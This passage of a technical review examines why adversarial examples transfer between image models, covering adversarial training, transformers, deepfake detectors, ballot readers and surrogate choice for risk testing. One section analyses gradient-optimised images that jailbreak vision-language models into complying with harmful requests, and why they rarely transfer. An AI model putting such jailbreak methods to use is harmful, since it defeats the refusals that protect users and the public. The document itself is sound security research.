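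Better transferred attacks followed. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, argued that defended networks look at different parts of a picture than ordinary networks do. A perturbation that fits an ordinary surrogate's gradient too closely will then miss what the defended network relies on. To make the perturbation less specific, they averaged the surrogate's gradient over copies of the image shifted by a few pixels. Because a convolutional network responds in nearly the same way to a slightly shifted image, this is roughly equivalent to blurring the gradient at the original image:

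x′ = x + ε·sign(W ∗ ∇ₓJ(x, y))

The operation ∗ replaces each entry of the gradient with a weighted average of its neighbours, and W is the grid of weights, here 15 × 15 and largest at the centre. The blurring also works with iterative attacks.

The table shows how often attacks computed on four ordinary networks together, with a budget of 16/255, succeeded against the three ensemble-trained networks from 2017.

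| Attack | Inception v3, two fixed networks | Inception v3, three fixed networks | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| Iterative, with momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| The same, with random resizing and padding | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| The same, with blurred gradients | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

The last attack had an average success rate of 82% against eight defences, including the top three from the final round of the competition. With changes this large allowed, some of the errors could come from damage to the image, but FGSM had the same limit on how much it could change each pixel and succeeded far less often.

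Ensemble training had therefore taught these networks to resist a particular kind of perturbation, but had left most of what they shared with ordinary networks in place. One of the four surrogates was an Inception v3, a design that had also supplied one-step perturbations for training all three defences. Learning to resist a network's one-step perturbations evidently gives little protection against a better attack computed on the same kind of network.

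### Training on iterative attacks

Mądry and colleagues aimed to minimize the largest loss that any attack could cause within the budget, not just the loss under FGSM. If the training attack comes close to that maximum, the network can't lower its training loss by hiding adversarial examples, because the attack would still find them. FGSM was too weak for this. Networks trained on FGSM images with large budgets overfitted to those images and showed no resistance to PGD, so Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD from a random starting point.

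No one can check exactly how close PGD comes to the largest possible loss in a deep network. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The attacks ended at many different points, with perturbations nearly at right angles to one another, but the final losses for each image were very similar. A point with much higher loss could still exist, though gradient-based attacks would rarely find it.

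Network size also mattered. When they trained small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image, even though networks of that size could learn the ordinary task. Separating whole regions around the images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. For CIFAR-10 they used a residual network with ten times the usual width. The table gives its accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

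| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinary copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separate adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, computed on the network itself | 45.8% |

The white-box attack did the most damage, as expected when a network's gradients are informative. The order was reversed in the Inception v3 network trained on one-step attacks. Attacks from an ordinary copy, which would normally transfer very well, lowered this network's accuracy by only 1.3 points.

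Later attacks might transfer better, as happened with the ensemble-trained networks. But no transferred attack can do more damage than the best white-box attack with the same perturbation budget. If 20-step PGD is close to the best, the network's accuracy will stay at roughly 45% or higher whatever surrogate the attacker uses. Ensemble-trained networks had no comparable floor, because strong white-box attacks still fooled them often.

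Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images below the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training. Even the adversarially trained network that Crawford and colleagues tested in 2026 misclassified more than a third of attacked CIFAR-10 images at the same budget.

The results on MNIST looked much better, with 89.3% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack at ε = 0.3, but the digits make this easy. Tramèr and colleagues point out that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly black or white, and only 6% have a brightness between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to black or white therefore undoes almost any perturbation of up to 0.3. With this rounding step and no adversarial training, an ordinary network was at least 88.6% accurate under a white-box iterative attack. Neither this network nor the one trained by Mądry and colleagues resisted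 much beyond the perturbations it was built for. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20° before the attack, both networks fell to 65% accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 results fit the view that models rely on the same fragile features. A network trained against PGD can't rely on patterns that a small perturbation reverses, so an attack that reverses them to fool an ordinary network should have little effect on it. The drop in clean accuracy also fits, because fragile features help predict the label. Mądry and colleagues also found that as they enlarged the networks, the surrogate's and target's gradients became less correlated and transferred attacks did less damage. The gradient view predicts this, provided that the target's gradients aren't masked.

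The experiment also shows that the photographs alone don't make the shared weakness inevitable, because the same architecture can learn the same task from them without becoming easy to fool in the ways that ordinary networks are. This agrees with the proofs by Vardi and colleagues, in which robust networks exist but ordinary training doesn't find them. The experiment doesn't settle whether the data or the training matters more, because adversarial training changes both the images the network sees and the goal it learns to meet.

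### What robust networks still share

Adversarially trained networks share a weakness. On CIFAR-10, the seven-step attack lowered the target's accuracy by 23 points when computed on a separate robust copy (the surrogate) and by 37 points when computed on the target itself. The transferred attack therefore did about 60% as much damage as the white-box attack. Among images that fooled the surrogate, the share that also fooled the target may have been above 60%, because the attack probably failed on the surrogate for about half of the images.

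One explanation is that robust training leaves a network fewer patterns to use, so different networks learn the same ones. *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether robust networks represent images more similarly than standard networks do. Ordinary comparisons of two networks can exaggerate their similarity, because features tend to occur together in photographs. If one network detects a dog by its ears and another by its fur, their activations will match on most dogs.

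To separate such features, Jones and colleagues rebuilt images from one network's features, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. A network that relies on other features will respond differently to the rebuilt images. The researchers found that networks of different design were less alike than previously thought, but became more alike as their robustness increased.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. It compared which changes to an image leave each network's internal activations the same. With ordinary training, these changes overlapped heavily between ResNets. With adversarial training, they also overlapped heavily between ResNets and VGG networks. They overlapped less between a robust network and an ordinary one, which is consistent with the poor transfer of attacks from an ordinary copy to the network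 trained by Mądry and colleagues.

Robust and ordinary networks aren't completely separate, however. Jones and colleagues describe their representations as highly entangled, and *Uncovering Universal Features* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that the features of one slightly robust network may reveal something about every ordinary network trained on the same kind of data. Adversarial training with a small budget may therefore remove what is peculiar to one network while keeping much of what ordinary networks share.

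*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) used four measures of similarity and three image datasets to test the claim that robust networks converge more widely. On ImageNet, the networks' responses to ordinary photographs became more similar as the training budget grew. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed a significant trend. When the images were altered to contain a single network's features, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets.

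On ordinary photographs, pairs of networks trained with larger budgets gave the same answer less often. Some of this is expected, because more robust networks are usually less accurate and so make more errors on which they can differ. But Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, which turns features into class scores, and retraining that layer made the predictions more alike. Two robust networks can thus detect much the same features in an image and still weigh them differently. A perturbation that disrupts those features could fool both networks but lead them to different wrong labels.

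## Does the explanation hold for vision-language and other current models?

Most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and let each patch draw information from all the others. Others are vision-language models, which pass what they extract from the image to a language model that writes an answer. Adversarial examples transfer readily to some of these models and hardly at all to others.

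### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) computed eight attacks on convolutional networks with a budget of 16/255, then tried them on other convolutional networks and on four transformers. The table gives success rates for five of the attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and its middle columns are averages.

| Attack | Four other convolutional networks | Four transformers | ViT-B/16 (one of the four) |
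|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 62.9% | 29.6% | 15.7% |
| ILPD | 81.9% | 61.0% | 46.1% |
| P2FA | 94.5% | 68.1% | 39.4% |
| BFA | 91.6% | 72.8% | 49.5% |
| LTA | 90.9% | 86.5% | 71.3% |

All eight attacks transferred less well to the transformers, but the drop varied between transformers. P2FA fooled Visformer-S 85.1% of the time and Swin-T 82.5%, about twice its rate on ViT-B/16. Visformer-S contains some convolutions, and Swin-T lets each patch attend only to nearby patches, so both process images a little more like a convolutional network. The difference between convolutional networks and transformers therefore seems to be one of degree.

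Shaar and colleagues propose a new attack called LTA. It changes the compressed code that an image generator's autoencoder assigns to the picture, rather than the pixels themselves, and then decodes the result. This mostly produces smooth changes over broad areas. LTA did slightly worse than P2FA and BFA on convolutional networks but much better on transformers. The view that models rely on the same fragile features can explain this if the fine-grained features are specific to one family and the broad ones are common to both. But LTA penalizes changes beyond 16/255 without forbidding them, so some of its perturbations may exceed the budget. It also averages over randomly resized and cropped copies of the image, which could improve transfer by itself.

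All the surrogates in these tests were convolutional, so the results can't show whether transformers share more with one another than with convolutional networks.

### Deepfake detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, used both convolutional networks and transformers as surrogates and as targets. They trained 60 detectors to tell real pictures of faces from manipulated ones, one for each combination of six network architectures (three convolutional and three transformer), two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the sets each contained one type of manipulation, and the fifth contained all four.

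The researchers altered 2,000 manipulated pictures, within a budget of 8/255, so that one detector, the surrogate, would call them real. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, and CW–EOT, which is designed to fool the surrogate by a set margin even when the picture is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or noisy. Both attacks fooled the surrogate more than 99% of the time, but on average only 7.2% of the AutoAttack pictures and 19.5% of the CW–EOT pictures fooled another detector.

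To separate the causes, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that shared one characteristic with pairs that didn't, holding the other characteristics fixed. The table gives the increase in success rate, in percentage points.

| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
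| Family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Sharing only a family helped transfer much less than sharing a backbone. The feature view predicts the gain from shared training data, because detectors trained on the same manipulations should learn the same fragile clues. The gain from shared pretraining fits that view too, but it also fits the view that training produces the shared directions, since pretraining both exposes a network to data and sets its starting weights.

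None of the views predicts that the ranking changes with the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone respond similarly to small changes to an image, while detectors trained on the same data rely on overlapping clues, and that each attack exploits one kind of similarity more than the other. For example, a perturbation that has to survive rotation and rescaling might depend less on the details of one backbone. They didn't measure gradients or internal features, so their explanation remains a guess.

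The backbone effect may not be due to design alone, because two detectors with the same backbone and pretraining may have started from identical pretrained weights. Mamede and colleagues also trained only one detector for each combination, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

Attacks didn't always transfer well between detectors that shared some training data. The detectors trained on all four types of manipulation were trained on every picture used for the face-editing detectors, yet CW–EOT attacks transferred between these two groups only 13% to 14% of the time, compared with 24% to 34% for the other three types.

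### Printed ballots

Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, found much lower transfer rates between some models that read ballots. Their eight models classify each bubble as filled in or blank. For each model, they altered 500 pictures of bubbles by up to 16/255, using an attack that needs only the model's answers, not its gradients. They then printed and scanned the pictures and tested them on the other seven models.

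ResNet20, a small convolutional network, misclassified 3 of the 500 printed pictures (0.6%) made to fool ProtoPNet-VGG16. Acharya and colleagues emphasize this result because ResNet20 had correctly classified every printed picture made to fool it with this kind of attack. The result shows that ResNet20 isn't perfectly robust, but it is very weak evidence about what the two models share. ProtoPNet-VGG16 correctly classified all the printed pictures made to fool it, because printing and scanning had undone the attack, so by the strict definition of the transfer rate there were no adversarial examples to transfer.

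Adversarial examples transferred far more often between other pairs of models. CaiT, a transformer with 57 million parameters, misclassified 40.8% of the pictures made to fool a linear SVM with about 2,000 parameters, and the SVM misclassified 24.2% of those made to fool CaiT. The view that models learn similar linear weights predicts this fairly well, because a linear model can do the task almost perfectly. Both models probably tell filled bubbles from blank ones mainly by how dark the pixels are.

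The highest rates in the study came from a version of VGG-16 whose units communicate in pulses. It misclassified exactly 50% of the pictures made for each of the other seven models. These rates are the least informative in the study, because half of the pictures showed blank bubbles and half showed filled ones, so a model that always gave the same answer would also get exactly 50% wrong. It seems more likely that the altered and printed pictures confused this model in general than that it shared an equally large weakness with seven different models.

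### Images that jailbreak vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and writes a reply. In a common design, an image encoder turns the image into features, a small network called a connector converts these into a form a language model can read, and the language model writes the answer. A jailbreak is an input that makes such a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

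In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 publicly available models, using gradients to search for images that would jailbreak many of them. Each image had to work for a wide range of requests, including some that were not used to compute it.

Each image jailbroke the model it was computed on but had little or no effect on other models, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. An image computed on eight models together jailbroke all eight, in about as many steps as an attack on a single model, but it didn't jailbreak any model outside the group.

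Images transferred only between near-copies of the same model. Schaeffer and colleagues took four models that had started from identical weights, including the connector's random weights, and had trained on overlapping data. An image computed on one of them raised the others' score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The model it was computed on scored about 87.5%. Further training weakened the effect. An image computed on a model after one pass through its training data raised the same model's score after three passes only from about 30% to about 40%.

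An adversarial image computed on eight nearly identical models worked almost perfectly on a ninth, except when the ninth was a model that had gone through an extra stage of training in which only the connector changed. No image computed on the other models transferred to that one.

These results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the feature view, which predicts that models with the same image encoder share its fragile features. The gradient view explains them better. All three parts of the model shape the gradient with respect to the image, so two models with different connectors can have very different gradients even if the other two parts are the same. The role of the starting weights also fits the view that training produces the shared directions. However, Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure how closely the gradients align.

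They suggest instead that the attacker has too much freedom. An image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^1,900,000 different images. They estimate that a short text attack has only about 10^100 possibilities. With so many possible images, an attack may find one that jailbreaks each of the eight models separately, without exploiting anything they share. This would explain why eight models were no harder to jailbreak than one. But attacks on ImageNet classifiers also have enormous freedom, and Liu and colleagues found that using several surrogates helped those attacks a lot.

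The attacker's goal probably also matters. A jailbreak has to make the model write a long answer of a particular kind, so it is closer to a targeted attack than to an untargeted one. Targeted attacks computed on a single ImageNet network also rarely transferred. In both cases, the models' boundaries may lie close together around the correct answer, but crossing them may not lead to the same distant answer in each model.

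### Why other attacks on these models succeed

Some attacks on commercial image-and-text models have worked much better. For example, the 2026 attack whose success depended strongly on the budget succeeded in 60% of cases on average at 16/255. Success rates for these models can refer to very different tasks, so these results are compatible with the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found.

Making a model misidentify what is in a picture is easier than jailbreaking it. Changing the image encoder's features may be enough to cause a misidentification, so the attacker can use a publicly available encoder as the surrogate and ignore the connector and the language model. The feature view predicts that the attack will transfer if the target's encoder relies on similar features. A jailbreak has to produce a precise effect in the language model, and the connector can disrupt the attack before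 it gets there. Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that two papers on misidentification reported transfer, whereas results for jailbreaks were mixed.

The perturbation budget doesn't explain the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues let every pixel take any value when they counted the possible images, and starting from a photograph or from random noise made no difference. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 has far fewer images to choose from, yet can do better when the goal is easier.

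The scoring method can change the results a lot. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, judge whether each answer was both harmful and useful, and compared the scores with those for an unoptimized image. Niu and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that jailbreak images do transfer, counted any answer as a success, even nonsense, if it didn't begin with one of a list of refusal phrases.

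Niu and colleagues reported a success rate of about 25% for one target, LLaVA. The models tested by Schaeffer and colleagues gave harmful answers roughly that often without any attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA a prompt from one of the published examples with no image, it wrote almost the same harmful answer, so the image had apparently contributed nothing in that case.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a different search might have found transferable jailbreak images. They had too little computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

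### Perturbing the input or the representation

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from some of the same researchers, proposes a general explanation. It argues that perturbations of a model's input can transfer to another model, but perturbations of its internal representation (the list of activations in one of its layers) transfer only if the two models' representations are geometrically aligned.

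Suppose one network stores its evidence for "cat" in the first of two hidden units and another stores the same evidence in the second. For some picture, the first network's representation and output weights are both (1, 0), and the second network's are both (0, 1). Both networks give a score of 1, and they agree on every other picture, so any change to the pixels changes both scores equally. But adding (−2, 0) to each network's representation lowers the first network's score to −1 and leaves the second's at 1.

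In general, let the first network have the score w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x. The second computes the same function with the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Adding δ to the representation changes the two scores by

w·δ and w·(Qδ)

If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most effective perturbation of a given length for the first network, the ratio of the second change to the first is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This cosine has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√H, where H is the number of units in the layer. With 4,096 units, the change in the second network's score is typically less than 2% of the change in the first's, and half the time it is in the wrong direction for the attacker.

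The typical size of the harm to the second network falls only as 1/√H, although Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling exponentially with H. The chance that the ratio exceeds a fixed level, such as 10%, does fall exponentially.

The gradient view already predicts this result. The weights w and Qᵀw are the gradients of the two scores with respect to the representations, so the ratio is the cosine from the formula of Demontis and colleagues, applied to a hidden layer instead of the input. The proof helps less to explain why input attacks transfer, because it assumes that the two networks compute exactly the same function. Separately trained networks don't, and the puzzle is why they still share so many adversarial examples.

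Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers by training ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. They looked for a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another. When they perturbed the pixels, the attack fooled new networks about as often as the surrogates used to find it, or slightly less often. When they perturbed a hidden layer, the attack still fooled the surrogates but mostly failed on new networks. Perturbations of the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' early layers had not diverged much.

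The pixel attacks may not have depended on a shared weakness, because their ℓ∞ budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget let each pixel change by 64 brightness levels, enough to add visible features of the other class.

Tests on language models gave a similar result. Perturbations of the internal representation rarely transferred between independently developed models, although text attacks can transfer between such models. The perturbations did transfer well between 13 versions of one model that differed only in later training. The average cosine similarity between two models' representations of the same text was above 0.9 for these versions and below 0.05 for independent models. In a test on vision-language models, text attacks also seemed to transfer better between models built on related language models. For both kinds of attack, transfer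 is broadly better between models that are more similar internally, although the internal attacks varied a lot in strength from run to run.

Gupta and colleagues explain the failed image jailbreaks by treating an image as a perturbation of the language model's representation, because the language model receives it only through the encoder and the connector. This stretches the distinction between inputs and representations, because the pixels are an input that all the models share. If two models computed the same function of the pixels, the proof would guarantee perfect transfer, so the failures show that the models respond differently to these unusual images. The proof can't explain why they do.

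In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues perturbed the image's features after the connector, using only the language model to compute the perturbation. These attacks did transfer. The researchers attribute this to aligned representations, but when they compared the models' features after the connector for 100 ordinary pictures, no two models had similar features. Transfer probably depends on how the language models respond to a change in the features, not on where ordinary pictures lie among them. The success of these attacks and the failure to jailbreak the model whose connector had extra training suggest that most image jailbreaks fail to transfer because the connectors differ.

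This explanation may not extend to every current model. Gupta and colleagues tested only models with a separate encoder and connector, but some models process images and text together from the first layer.

### Choosing surrogates for a test

A company measuring its model's exposure to transferred attacks can't test every surrogate an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose testing at least three, including one similar to the target and one dissimilar to it. They expect similar surrogates to share more adversarial examples with the target, and dissimilar ones to reveal weaknesses that the similar ones miss.

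Cox and Bunzel measure similarity by centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, CKA measures how similar the activations are for every pair of test inputs, then compares the two networks' sets of similarities to give a score from 0 to 1. They suggest a score of at least about 0.55 for a similar surrogate and at most about 0.35 for a dissimilar one. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 with one another, so relatively few pairs would meet either threshold. The paper reports no experiments of its own on how well a few surrogates chosen this way predict the success of attacks from other surrogates.

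CKA also can't detect rotations of a network's activations, and the argument about representations depends on them. A rotation leaves the similarity between every pair of inputs unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have a CKA score of 1. Yet a perturbation designed for one network's representation will usually have little effect on the other's. Gupta and colleagues found scores as high as 0.99 between independent language models, even though attacks on their representations rarely transferred. Rotations matter less for ordinary adversarial examples, which perturb the input, because rotating the activations doesn't change how a network responds to its input.

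The deepfake results show that testing with only a few surrogates can understate vulnerability. Mamede and colleagues also counted a picture as vulnerable if any of its altered versions, from any allowed surrogate and either attack, fooled the target. They excluded surrogates that shared the target's backbone or had trained on all of the target's manipulated pictures. On average, 64.5% of the pictures were still vulnerable, compared with success rates of 7.2% and 19.5% for the two attacks with a single surrogate. The 64.5% figure is an upper limit, because a real attacker would need feedback from the target to know which version to use.

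This supports including dissimilar surrogates, although many of the surrogates in this test shared the target's pretraining, which had the largest effect on CW–EOT attacks. A tester who varies only the backbone and the training data could miss the target's vulnerability to surrogates that share its pretraining, and attackers can often download the same pretrained weights.

A company can also run white-box attacks on its own model. No transferred attack can do more damage than the best white-box attack with the same budget, so a model that withstands that attack will also withstand transferred ones. But testers can't be sure they have found the best attack, and surrogates are most useful when the model's own gradients may be misleading.
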